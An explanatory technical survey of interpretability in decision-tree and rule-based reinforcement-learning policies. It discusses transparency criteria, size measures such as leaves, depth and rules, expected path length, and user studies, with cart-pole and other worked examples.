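# Interpretability of decision-tree and rule-based reinforcement-learning policies: criteria, measures and evidence from users

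## Decision-tree and rule-based policies, and what "interpretable" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The return is the total reward over one run, or episode; some authors discount it so that later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means searching for a policy with a high expected return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives much the same definitions and adds that a policy may be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action.

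Many of the best-performing policies are neural networks, which contain thousands to millions of numbers that interact in non-linear ways. A policy can also be a decision tree or a list of rules. A tree policy has tests on the state at its inner nodes and actions at its leaves, so a person can at least read it. Researchers often call such policies interpretable for that reason, but the word covers several different properties, and a tree can have one of them without the others.

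### A four-leaf tree for balancing a pole

Cart-pole is a standard practice task in which an agent pushes a cart along a frictionless track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library, documents the version described here on its *Cart Pole* page. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, with negative numbers meaning left and positive numbers meaning right. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps, so the highest possible return is 500.

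Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained small trees on this task and found that four leaves are enough for a near-optimal return. They describe the four paths of one such tree in words. If the pole leans left and is turning further left, push left; this drives the cart under the pole and swings the pole back to the right. The mirror case gets a push to the right. If the pole leans one way but is turning the other, keep pushing towards the side on which it leans, which speeds up its return. With every threshold set to zero, their description gives this tree:

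```
Is the pole's angular velocity below 0 (turning left)?
|-- yes: Is the pole's angle below 0 (leaning left)?
|        |-- yes: push LEFT
|        |-- no:  push RIGHT
|-- no:  Is the pole's angle below 0 (leaning left)?
         |-- yes: push LEFT
         |-- no:  push RIGHT
```

To find the action for a state, a person starts at the top test, the root, and follows the answers down to a leaf. The tests along the way form the state's path. One example start state in Gymnasium's documentation has cart position 0.036, cart velocity −0.089, pole angle −0.056 radians (about 3 degrees to the left) and angular velocity −0.063. The angular velocity is below zero, so the path takes the upper branch. The angle is also below zero, so the path ends at "push left". This path uses two comparisons and doesn't test the cart's position or velocity.

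The two lower tests in this tree are identical, and so are the leaves under them. The root test therefore has no effect, and the tree always pushes towards the side on which the pole leans, whichever way the pole is turning. Vos and Verwer describe the two branches of their root as "almost equal", so any effect of the angular velocity in the trained tree must come from the small difference between them. Suppose, for illustration, that the upper branch compares the angle with 0.01 and the lower branch with −0.01. A pole that leans 0.005 radians to the right then gets a push to the left if it is turning left and a push to the right if it is turning right. Inside that narrow band, the push slows the pole's swing. A reader who relies on the verbal summary of the tree will predict the action correctly in nearly every state but miss the effect of angular velocity within this band.

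### Rule lists, oblique tests and soft trees

A rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the action. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tree in which the "true" branch of every test leads straight to a leaf. The collapsed cart-pole tree is a very short rule list: if the pole leans left, push left; otherwise push right.

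An ordinary test compares one feature of the state with a threshold, while an oblique test compares a weighted sum of several features. For cart-pole, an oblique test could be "angle + 0.5 × angular velocity is above 0" (the weight is again only an illustration). Combining features in one test makes the tree shorter, but the reader has to multiply, add, and work out what the sum means.

A soft tree, or differentiable decision tree, replaces the yes or no of each test with a weight between 0 and 1. Silva and colleagues compute the weight for a state x as

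μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

where β holds one weight per feature, φ is the threshold and α sets how steeply the answer moves from 0 to 1. The node's output is then μ(x) times the output of its "true" branch plus 1 − μ(x) times the output of its "false" branch, so every leaf contributes something to every decision. Small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output, and this is what lets researchers train the tree by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks.

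Few people could follow a soft tree by hand. Silva and colleagues therefore harden it after training, keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node and the most probable action at each leaf. On cart-pole, the mean return barely changed, from 500 to 499.5. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the mean return of their best tree fell from 97.9 to −88. The hardened tree that people read can therefore behave very differently from the soft tree that did well in training.

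### Two ways to get a tree policy

One way to get a tree policy is distillation, which trains a neural network first and then fits a tree to imitate its actions. VIPER, the best-known distillation method, starts with a network that estimates the return of each action in each state. It then collects states and the network's chosen actions, prioritizing states where the choice matters most, and fits a tree to them.

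The other way is to train the tree directly. Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO, starts from a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. It runs the current tree for 10,000 steps, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, shifts the action probabilities accordingly and fits a new tree to the shifted probabilities. In their main experiments they repeat this 1,500 times and keep the best deterministic tree. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, instead change the task so that at each step the agent either acts or, for a small penalty, tests one feature. The policy it learns then corresponds exactly to a tree.

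Saulières counts 17 works that fit a tree to an existing policy and 10 that learn one directly, though four of those 10 do not aim at interpretability. Neither approach is better on every task. A distilled tree depends on the policy it is fitted to. In Vos and Verwer's tests on Navigation3D, where the agent has to cross a grid without vanishing, VIPER's teacher network and the tree distilled from it both had a return of 0, while DTPO, which trains a tree directly, reached 49.3. On a large frozen-lake maze, VIPER did better, with 0.62 against 0.15 for DTPO.

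Which policy runs matters more for interpretability. If an engineer deploys a tree distilled from a network, anyone who reads the tree is reading the controller itself. If the network remains the controller, the tree only describes it, and that description is only as good as its fidelity, the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action.

### Lipton's notions of transparency

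In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine-learning researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Although he wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and explicitly left out reinforcement learning, researchers who work on tree policies have adopted his terms.

Lipton first distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn about a model after training. A tree that describes a network is a post-hoc explanation if the network still selects the actions, and Lipton warned that such explanations can be both plausible and misleading. A tree that selects the actions itself may be transparent. Lipton considers the transparency of the whole model, its parts and the algorithm that trained it.

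**Simulatability** is transparency of the whole model. Lipton's strictest definition requires that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. His more practical one requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He points out that a tree can meet theSECOND definition but not the first, because the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of a path. If every path in a binary tree has ten tests, working out one action takes ten comparisons, but understanding the whole tree means grasping 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves.

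The four-leaf tree is simulatable in both senses. Vos and Verwer's tree for a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down, is a borderline case. They report that it has 29 nodes and concede that it may be too large to interpret completely, though anyone can still trace a single state through it. They explain the branches for a cart far to the left or far to the right, but they don't analyse the branch for the middle of the track, which handles raising the pole and keeping it upright.

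Topin and colleagues apply Lipton's notions to tree policies one by one and attach a condition to each. They call tree policies simulatable if they are "sufficiently small", but do not specify a size. Lipton gives no number either. He calls "reasonable" time subjective and suggests that the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since three orders of magnitude separate a tree of four leaves from one of four thousand. Lipton concludes that neither decision trees nor rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

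**Decomposability** means that each part of a model (every input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a tree node that can be described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This criterion rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, so Topin and colleagues treat trees with interpretable inputs as decomposable. The cart-pole tree is decomposable because anyone can picture a leaning pole. If its two features were unlabelled outputs of a neural network, the comparisons would be just as easy, but nobody could say what they meant.

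*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats Lipton's notions of transparency as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If simulatability means working out the output by hand, this is wrong for trees. A person can trace a four-leaf tree over nameless features without a mistake, which makes the tree simulatable but not decomposable. The nesting can be defended only under a stricter definition of simulatability. The survey leans towards one when it requires that a human can think and reason about the model as a whole.

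**Algorithmic transparency**, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, whereas nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning will work on a new problem. Topin and colleagues list this notion too, but under it they say that trees are verifiable, meaning that formal methods can check properties of the finished policy. Verifiability is valuable in a safety-critical system, but it is a different property. A perfectly readable tree can still fail Lipton's test if nobody fully understands the process that trained it, and many tree policies do fail. VIPER starts from a deep network, Topin and colleagues use one during training, and Vos and Verwer say that their method can get stuck in local optima.

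The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has since drifted further. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton's framework and defines the term as a fully open mathematical process from input to output, which covers the model but not its training. Lipton advised that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, and that advice still needs repeating, especially for algorithmic transparency.

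### Who does the testing

A fixed definition does not settle how to check whether a given tree meets it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. It asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers, while an earlier study it cites measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's true output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* instead caps the depth of its standard decision trees to ensure that they are simulatable, without testing at this point whether people can simulate them.

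Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evidence of interpretability into three levels. They define a system as interpretable if it can be explained to a person in terms that person understands, so interpretability depends partly on the person.

The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, which tests explanations with real users on the real task. A study might test whether an explanation helps doctors make diagnoses, for instance by catching more errors. The baseline is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. For tree policies, an experiment might give firefighters the tree that steers a pair of fire-tracking drones, a task that Silva and colleagues simulated with such readers in mind. These studies take a lot of time and need experts who are willing to take part.

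Human-grounded evaluation still tests people, but on a task simple enough for lay participants. In forward simulation, one of the experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. This suits tree policies very well. Silva and colleagues ran a small version in which 15 participants got a tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network for cart-pole and predicted what each would do in five sample states. Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose counterfactual simulation, in which participants say what must change in the input to get a different output. For the state traced above, the pole would have to lean right.

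Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher picks a formal quantity, such as the number of leaves, as a proxy for how well a person would understand the model. A proxy takes little effort to measure, and an algorithm can optimise it directly. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, a researcher may show that a new method produces sparser models than its rivals, but only if experiments with people have already shown that sparsity is the right quantity to measure. They list the choice of proxy for each application as an open problem. They also suggest that smaller models may not always be better, because experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

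Their main recommendation is therefore that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it. A paper that reports only leaf counts has shown that its trees are small, but not that anyone understands them.

All of this is harder for a policy than for a classifier. A classifier labels one case, and the next case usually arrives regardless of the label. Lipton describes an exception, a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would lose the care that had lowered their risk. Policies normally involve this kind of feedback. A cart-pole controller acts up to 500 times in an episode, and each push changes the numbers on which the next choice depends. Someone who can trace any state through the four-leaf tree may still not know whether the cart will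 stay on the track. The episode ends if the cart moves too far, but the tree doesn't test the cart's position, so the answer depends on both the tree and the physics. The policy's behaviour also determines which states occur, and a branch that takes up half the page may cover states that the running controller never reaches. Saulières accordingly separates methods that explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. The survey places tree policies in the first group, with the explanation of a single action following from the tree, and sequences have their own methods.

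## Counting nodes, leaves, depth and rules

The size of a tree policy is the easiest proxy to obtain for how well people would understand it. Researchers measure size in several ways, and the numbers are easy to confuse.

### How the counts are related

The number of nodes in a tree is the number of tests plus the number of leaves. Depth is the number of tests on the longest path from the root to a leaf.

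In a binary tree, the number of leaves determines the number of tests and the total number of nodes. The smallest tree is a single leaf with no tests. Larger trees grow from it by repeated splits, each of which replaces one leaf with a test and two new leaves. Each split therefore adds one test and a net one leaf, so a tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests and 2L − 1 nodes. For example, a tree with 8 leaves is the same size as a tree with 15 nodes.

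Depth has more freedom. A tree of depth D has at most 2^D leaves, so L leaves need a depth of at least log2 L, rounded up. The longest path can't hold more tests than the tree has, so the depth is at most L − 1. With eight leaves, the depth lies between 3 and 7, and both extremes are possible. Suppose a controller has eight force settings and chooses among them by a single feature x, which runs from 0 to 8:

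```
Balanced tree (depth 3)

x < 4?
|-- yes: x < 2?
|        |-- yes: x < 1?  yes: force 1,  no: force 2
|        |-- no:  x < 3?  yes: force 3,  no: force 4
|-- no:  x < 6?
         |-- yes: x < 5?  yes: force 5,  no: force 6
         |-- no:  x < 7?  yes: force 7,  no: force 8

Rule list (depth 7)

if x < 1:       force 1
else if x < 2:  force 2
else if x < 3:  force 3
else if x < 4:  force 4
else if x < 5:  force 5
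else if x < 6:  force 6
else if x < 7:  force 7
else:           force 8
```

Both policies have eight leaves, seven tests and 15 nodes, and they choose the same force for every x. They differ only in depth. The balanced tree is shallower, but a reader may well understand the rule list faster because its thresholds run in order.

A depth limit also constrains the number of leaves only loosely. A tree of depth 7 can have from 8 to 128 leaves.

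Papers count rules differently. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) counts each path from root to leaf as a rule, so its eight-leaf tree has eight rules. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves rule lists in which one rule can join several comparisons, or predicates, with "and", and it doesn't count the final "else". Its cart-pole policy pushes right if the angle is above −0.02 and the angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left, which counts as one rule with two predicates. Written as a tree with one comparison per node, the same policy has two tests and three leaves. The difference can be larger for longer lists, because a state can fail a joint condition at either comparison, and the tree then needs a copy of the remaining rules in both places.

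### Limits, penalties and reported sizes

The simplest use of a count is as a hard limit during training. Vos and Verwer allow 16 leaves in their main comparison, while Xiong and colleagues fix the depth at 3 and search for the best tree within it. A tree often grows to fill its limit, so its leaf count can reflect the researcher's setting more than the difficulty of the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled neural networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. They note that cart-pole needs far fewer, and Vos and Verwer had found four sufficient, but that the tree keeps growing if allowed. On MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to leave a valley, Ringer and Tokic's tree stopped at 340 leaves even under a limit of 2,048.

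A penalty is more flexible, since it lets a policy grow if the extra return pays for the extra size. Shahnazari and colleagues score each rule list by

fitness = mean return − λ × number of predicates

where λ sets the price of a predicate. Their cart-pole rule earned the full return of 500 and scored slightly below that after the deduction for two predicates. Such a penalty can change sizes drastically. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compares an evolutionary method for classification trees with and without one. With the penalty, the tree sizes were 7 and 20 in two comparisons; without it, they were 1,600 and 2,201.

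Other papers limit one count and report another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student seminar project on pole balancing, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) limit the tree's depth because it bounds the longest path an auditor has to trace. They then count the leaves to see how many force levels the tree has compressed the network's continuous output into.

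A small reported size can also be meaningless. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled agents for two Atari games, and in both games the agent trained with one of their three algorithms always took the same action. A tree fitted to such an agent is a single leaf, the smallest possible tree. Qian and colleagues rightly set these cases aside as uninformative.

### Growing a tree only when it pays

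*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) builds a preference for small trees into learning, on the stated assumption that smaller trees are more interpretable. Its algorithm starts with one leaf and never removes a test, so the tree's final size depends on when the algorithm adds tests.

Each leaf stores an estimated return, or Q-value, for every action. It also keeps a list of candidate splits, each consisting of a feature and a threshold, with separate Q-values for the states on either side. At every training step, the algorithm does the following:

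1. It finds the leaf for the current state and takes the action with the highest Q-value there, or sometimes a random action.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves the leaf's Q-value for that action towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). This is the reward plus the value of the best next action, discounted by γ. It also updates the Q-values of each candidate on the side where the state falls.
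3. It updates its record of how often the agent visits each node and each side of each candidate.
4. It estimates the gain from every candidate at this leaf and compares the largest gain with a threshold.
5. If the gain is above the threshold, it splits the leaf and resets the threshold to its starting value. Otherwise it lowers the threshold slightly, to 0.9999 of its previous value in the experiments.

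The estimated gain is

gain = V × [v_left × (best Q on the left − Q) + v_right × (best Q on the right − Q)]

where Q is the leaf's current value for the action just taken, v_left and v_right are the shares of the leaf's visits that fall on each side, and V is the share of all steps that reach the leaf.

In an invented example, a leaf gets 20% of all steps, its Q-values are 10 for action A and 8 for action B, and the agent has just taken A. One candidate split divides the visits equally between states where A is worth 14 and B 12, and states where A is worth 6 and B 4. The values differ greatly between the two groups, but A is the better action in both. The gain is 0.2 × [0.5 × (14 − 10) + 0.5 × (6 − 10)] = 0, so the leaf is not split. Another candidate, also with equal visits, separates states where A is worth 14 and B 4 from states where A is worth 6 and B 12. The agent would do better to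 switch to B in the second group, and the gain is 0.2 × [0.5 × (14 − 10) + 0.5 × (12 − 10)] = 0.6.

Older methods could also make the first split. The Pyeatt Method, which Roth and colleagues use for comparison, splits a leaf when the history of its Q-values seems to come from two distributions. Such a split makes the value estimates more accurate, even if it changes no action.

Over ten trials on RobotNav, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, the Pyeatt Method produced trees averaging 194.2 nodes, with a mean return of −75.73. Conservative Q-Improvement averaged 20.2 nodes and a return of −18.59 when tuned for return. When it was tuned for size, every tree had 7 nodes (three tests and four leaves). The mean return was then −27.20, but one failed trial accounts for most of the difference. The other nine averaged −18.825, practically the same as the trees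 tuned for return.

The constant size of 7 may be partly due to the training schedule. In the runs tuned for size, the threshold started at 10 million and was multiplied by 0.9999 at each step. At that rate it takes about 166,000 steps to fall to a gain of 0.6, and a gain ten times larger or smaller changes this by only 23,000 steps. Training lasted 500,000 steps, so if the real gains were roughly this size, there was time for about three splits, which produce 7 nodes, regardless of the task. Roth and colleagues found that returns collapsed at starting thresholds above 100 million because the tree could no longer split often enough.

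### The limits that papers set

Work outside reinforcement learning also limits policy size. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, studies a shop's rules for deciding who gets a promotion, and requires that a sales representative be able to state the whole policy in one sentence. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) limits the depth of trees that prescribe actions based on past data.

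| Work | Limit | Most leaves allowed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | A short sentence, with three clauses in the main application | Does not apply | People do not commonly understand sentences of more than five clauses |
| Xiong and colleagues | Depth 3 | 8 | Human comprehension |
| Vos and Verwer, main comparison | 16 leaves | 16 | "To maintain interpretability" |
| Vos and Verwer, size experiment | Up to 128 leaves | 128 | To see how return changes with size |
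| Al-Tamari and Kadour | Depth 7 | 128 | A balance between complexity and readability |
| Ringer and Tokic | 1,024 leaves | 1,024 | Limited computing power, and the same starting limit for every task |
| Shahnazari and colleagues | A maximum number of rules, chosen by the user | Varies | Control over complexity |
| *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* | A maximum depth d | Varies | Simple operation and a manageable search |

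Zhang takes the limit of five clauses from the literature on explainable AI. The other papers give a purpose for their limits but no evidence that the chosen number serves it, and they differ widely on how large a readable tree can be. Al-Tamari and Kadour say a tree of depth 7 has "exceptional human readability", although that depth allows sixteen times as many leaves as Xiong and colleagues' limit.

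Depth limits are often set partly to reduce computation, as *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* states explicitly. With k features that each take η values, the number of possible paths grows like η^k. If a path may use only d features, the number grows like C(k, d) × η^d, where C(k, d) is the number of ways to choose d features from k. For ten features with three values each, a depth limit of 3 reduces 59,049 combinations to 3,240. Xiong and colleagues likewise report that OMDT, an earlier method that finds an optimal tree for a fully known task, was practical only up to a depth of about 5 to 7. A limit set to make the search feasible may also help a reader, but only by coincidence.

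### One behaviour, many sizes

The four-leaf cart-pole tree in the previous section chooses the same action in every state as a tree with one test and two leaves. Leaf count, like all the other counts, therefore describes how a policy is written and can differ between trees that behave identically.

Some excess nodes are easy to remove. If both leaves under a test give the same action, the test has no effect, and one leaf can replace all three nodes. Repeating this from the bottom up sometimes reduces a whole branch to one leaf. Vos and Verwer prune every tree this way, including those from VIPER. Their own method produces pairs of leaves with the same action because its leaves hold action probabilities during training and are rounded to a single action at the end. Two neighbouring leaves that choose "left" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, both become "left".

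Their tree for the harder cart-pole task had a limit of 32 leaves. After merging, they write, it "only has 29 nodes". This could mean 29 leaves, or 29 nodes in total, of which 15 would be leaves. The comparison with "32 leaf nodes" in the same sentence suggests they mean leaves, but the wording is ambiguous. The difference matters because they say this tree may be too large to interpret exactly, yet a tree with 15 leaves would be within the limit of 16 that they set elsewhere to keep trees interpretable.

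Ringer and Tokic use the same merging step, yet describe the leaf count as "invariant to syntactic variations". Changes such as renaming a variable do leave the count the same, but removing redundant tests through merging lowers it without changing any predictions. They also doubt whether leaf counts are a sufficient measure, because a larger tree with clearly understandable attributes may be more readable than a smaller one.

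Rule lists contain the same kind of excess, even when the training penalises it. Shahnazari and colleagues report three rules and seven predicates for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing its tip above a given height. The third rule has no effect, because it chooses action 0 and so does the final "else". The second rule contains the same comparison twice. Removing the third rule and the repeated comparison leaves two rules and four predicates. The paper nevertheless describes each of the three rules as a distinct "behavioral motif".

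The MountainCar rule list from Shahnazari and colleagues has five rules and seven predicates. The third rule applies to every remaining state with a position above 0.30, and the fourth to every remaining state with a position below 0.60. Together they cover all positions, so no state reaches the fifth rule. Once the fifth rule is removed, the fourth is redundant too, because it chooses the same action as the "else". Three rules with five predicates therefore give the same policy. The useless rules could have survived the penalty because Shahnazari and colleagues may stop the search once it finds a near-optimal policy.

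Merging sibling leaves doesn't simplify the four-leaf cart-pole tree, because each of the lower tests leads to two different actions and the useless test is at the root. Finding the smallest equivalent tree is much harder. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) credits Zantema and Bodlaender with the first proof that this is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm solves every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that the problem remains hard even if the tree may be larger than necessary by any constant factor, such as 100. These results concern the worst case for trees over yes-or-no features, and a computer can search exhaustively for the smallest version of a very small tree. For larger trees, a published leaf count is usually only an upper bound on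 the number of leaves the behaviour requires.

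## How many tests a reader must follow for one decision

The number of tests on a state's path is the useful count for a person tracing that single state. Tree depth gives only the length of the longest path, which a running controller may rarely or never take.

### Expected path length

The expected path length is the average number of tests per decision while the policy runs:

expected path length = sum over all leaves of (share of time steps that end at the leaf × depth of the leaf)

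A researcher can estimate the average number of tests per decision by running the policy, recording which leaf each state reaches, and averaging the number of tests on the paths to those leaves. Another way to get the same number is to calculate the share of time steps on which the path includes each test, then add up these shares. The root test adds 1 to the total because every path includes it, and a test that no visited state reaches adds 0.

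The previous section gave two eight-leaf policies that choose among eight forces by a single feature x. Every leaf of the balanced tree has depth 3, so each decision takes 3 tests. The leaves of the rule list have depths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7, so a decision takes 35/8 = 4.375 tests on average if the controller uses all forces equally often. The average falls to about 1.98 if the controller uses force 1 half the time, force 2 a quarter of the time and so on, with the last two forces at 1/128 each. It rises to about 6.51 if the shares halve in the opposite order, starting from force 8.

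| Which forces the controller uses | Balanced tree | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 3 | 4.375 |
| Mostly force 1, with shares halving towards force 8 | 3 | 1.98 |
| Mostly force 8, with shares halving towards force 1 | 3 | 6.51 |

Both policies choose the same force in every state, so they also visit the same states. Which one is quicker to follow depends on how often the cart visits each state, and that depends on the environment as well as the tree. With more wind, the cart may spend its time in states that lead to different leaves, which would change the expected path length of the same tree.

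The average can also hide the hard cases. In the favourable row of the table, the rule list still takes seven tests on one time step in 64. If those steps are emergencies, people will most want to check the controller exactly where checking takes longest. Depth is worth reporting next to the average for this reason. (A computer follows the same path as a person, so the average also affects inference time, which some researchers use as a proxy of its own.)

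### The cost over a whole episode

Someone who audits a complete episode has to follow a path at every time step, so the total number of tests is the sum of the path lengths. If every episode lasts T steps, the expected total is T times the expected path length. A 500-step cart-pole episode takes 1,000 comparisons with the four-leaf tree from the first section and 500 with the equivalent one-test tree. These totals are upper bounds, since a reader who notices that two successive states fall in the same leaf can skip the second trace.

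Policies are harder to compare by tests per episode when the length of an episode depends on the policy. A cart-pole controller that uses two tests per decision and drops the pole after 20 steps requires only 40 tests, so it looks easier to read than a better controller that balances the pole for longer. In a task where the agent has to reach a goal, a good controller finishes early, so the count favors the better controller instead. If one robot reaches its goal in 20 steps with four tests per decision and another takes 60 steps with two, the first requires 80 tests per episode and the second 120, although the second is easier to follow at any single step.

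The number of tests per step suits a reader who checks occasional decisions, and the number per episode one who checks whole logs. The number per episode means little unless it is reported with the return and the episode length.

### Charging for each test during training

The tree sizes in the previous section came from limits or penalties on the tree as a whole. Iterative Bounding MDPs, the method of Topin and colleagues, instead charge for tests as the agent uses them. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task.) The policy never receives the state itself. Its input is a lower and an upper bound for each feature, and it has to pay to narrow them. On cart-pole, a time step runs as follows:

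1. All bounds start at their widest. For the pole's angle, these are −0.14 and 0.14 radians.
2. The agent chooses a real action or a test. A test names a feature and one of a few evenly spaced points between its current bounds. With three points, the possible thresholds for the angle are −0.07, 0 and 0.07.
3. If the agent picks a test, the environment compares the true value with the threshold and moves one bound. For a pole at −0.056 radians, testing the angle against 0 lowers the upper bound to 0. The pole and cart don't move, and the agent receives a small negative reward ζ, which is −0.01 in most of the experiments.
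4. The agent may now test again, with new thresholds between −0.14 and 0, or push the cart. A push moves the simulation forward, earns the normal reward and resets all bounds to their widest.

A procedure can extract the tree from the finished policy. It starts with the widest bounds and looks up the policy's choice. A real action becomes a leaf, while a test becomes a node and the procedure repeats for the bounds that follow from each answer. The tree reproduces the policy's behaviour exactly because the bounds are the policy's only input.

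After each push, the bounds return to their widest, so the policy's next input is always the same and doesn't show whether the push helped. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second value function that receives the full state. They use it to compute the learning targets but not to choose actions, so the final policy is still a tree.

### What the charge measures

Let r be the reward at time step t, d the number of tests before the action at that step, and γ the discount factor of the original task. If the tests themselves cause no discounting, the objective is

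J = expected sum over t of γ^t × (r + ζ × d)

Since ζ is negative, J is the return minus a charge for every test followed. Without discounting, and with episodes of fixed length T, it becomes

J = expected return − |ζ| × T × expected path length

The objective doesn't include the number of nodes or leaves. In the 200-step version of cart-pole that Topin and colleagues used, a perfect tree with one test per decision scores 200 − 2 = 198, while the four-leaf tree with its useless root test scores 196, so the objective favours removing that test. A branch that no state reaches adds nothing to the penalty, however large it is.

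The charge can even favour the larger of two equivalent trees. Imagine a cart that should brake if an alarm is on, or if it is moving fast on a wet track:

```
Smaller tree (3 tests, 4 leaves)

Alarm on?
|-- yes: BRAKE
|-- no:  Fast?
         |-- yes: Wet?  yes: BRAKE,  no: COAST
         |-- no:  COAST

Larger tree (4 tests, 5 leaves)

Fast?
|-- yes: Wet?
|        |-- yes: BRAKE
|        |-- no:  Alarm on?  yes: BRAKE,  no: COAST
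|-- no:  Alarm on?  yes: BRAKE,  no: COAST
```

Suppose that on 90% of time steps the cart is fast, the track is wet and the alarm is off, and that on the other 10% the cart is slow and the alarm is on. The smaller tree then takes 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 tests per decision on average, and the larger one takes 2. Both trees earn the same return, so J is higher for the larger tree.

Topin and colleagues write that, among trees with the best return, their optimum has the "lowest average leaf height". That is true only if each leaf is weighted by how often the controller reaches it. In a plain average over leaves, the smaller tree scores 2.25 and their optimum 2.4.

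They also describe a second penalty, a separate discount factor that slightly shrinks all later rewards with every test. This penalizes testing only when future rewards are positive. When they are negative, as in a task that deducts one point per step, shrinking them benefits the agent, so it has a reason to keep testing. Topin and colleagues avoided this problem in their task with negative rewards by setting the factor to 1 (no shrinking).

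That task was PrereqWorld, in which the agent builds a goal item out of other items. With seven types of item, the method's trees had average depths between 3.92 and 4.28, depending on the learning algorithm. Trees from VIPER, the distillation method, had average depths of 5.70 and 6.00 with two teachers. Returns were practically equal, from −4.08 to −4.00. Topin and colleagues attribute the difference in depth to VIPER's unconstrained teacher, which can learn needlessly complex behaviour that VIPER then copies. They report depth and node counts, but not the expected path length that the charge acts on.

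The second task was PotholeWorld, a three-lane road on which the first lane gives 10% less reward and the other two have potholes. One learning algorithm produced trees with an average depth of 9.74 and a return of 49.18, out of a possible 50. Another produced trees with an average depth of 1.04 and a return of 45.39. Always staying in the first lane returns about 45 and needs no tests, so the second set of trees had learned little more than that. The charge ζ was 0 in those runs, so it can't explain why these trees were so small. Topin and colleagues had found the best policy less often with a charge of 0.01.

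### Training with hidden features

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, ask why this kind of training is so difficult. Their explanation starts with the hidden features, which make the task a partially observable MDP, meaning that the agent receives only part of the state. An agent in such a task normally does best if it remembers what it has observed so far. A tree policy can't do that, because it must give the same test or action whenever the bounds are the same. It also can't choose at random, unless the reader accepts random choices in the tree.

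Known results make this combination look unpromising. Finding the best policy that uses no memory or randomness is NP-hard even with an exact model of the environment, and a randomized policy can beat every deterministic one. Learning by trial and error is harder still, because the value of an action under given bounds depends on the mix of true states behind those bounds, which changes with the policy. When the agent revises its choice under one set of bounds, its estimates for all the others may become wrong.

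Kohler and colleagues tested this on a grid of four cells, small enough to calculate the right answer by hand. The agent can move in four directions and earns 1 for every action it takes in the bottom-right cell. It needs only one test to move optimally, going right if it is in the left column and down otherwise. They trained six algorithms 100 times for each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, a range in which this one-test tree is best. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which repeats one action forever. At ζ = 0.5, ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, almost always produced a tree with no tests.

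They then tried many training settings at ζ = 0.5 and compared three versions of the task. Q-learning found the best policy in about 3% of runs when it had only the bounds, and in about 50% both when it also had the true position and on the plain grid without tests. Adding a second value function with access to the full state, as Topin and colleagues do, helped but did not solve the problem. These rates include runs with poor settings, so they understate what careful tuning could achieve, but the gap between 3% and 50% is large for a four-cell grid.

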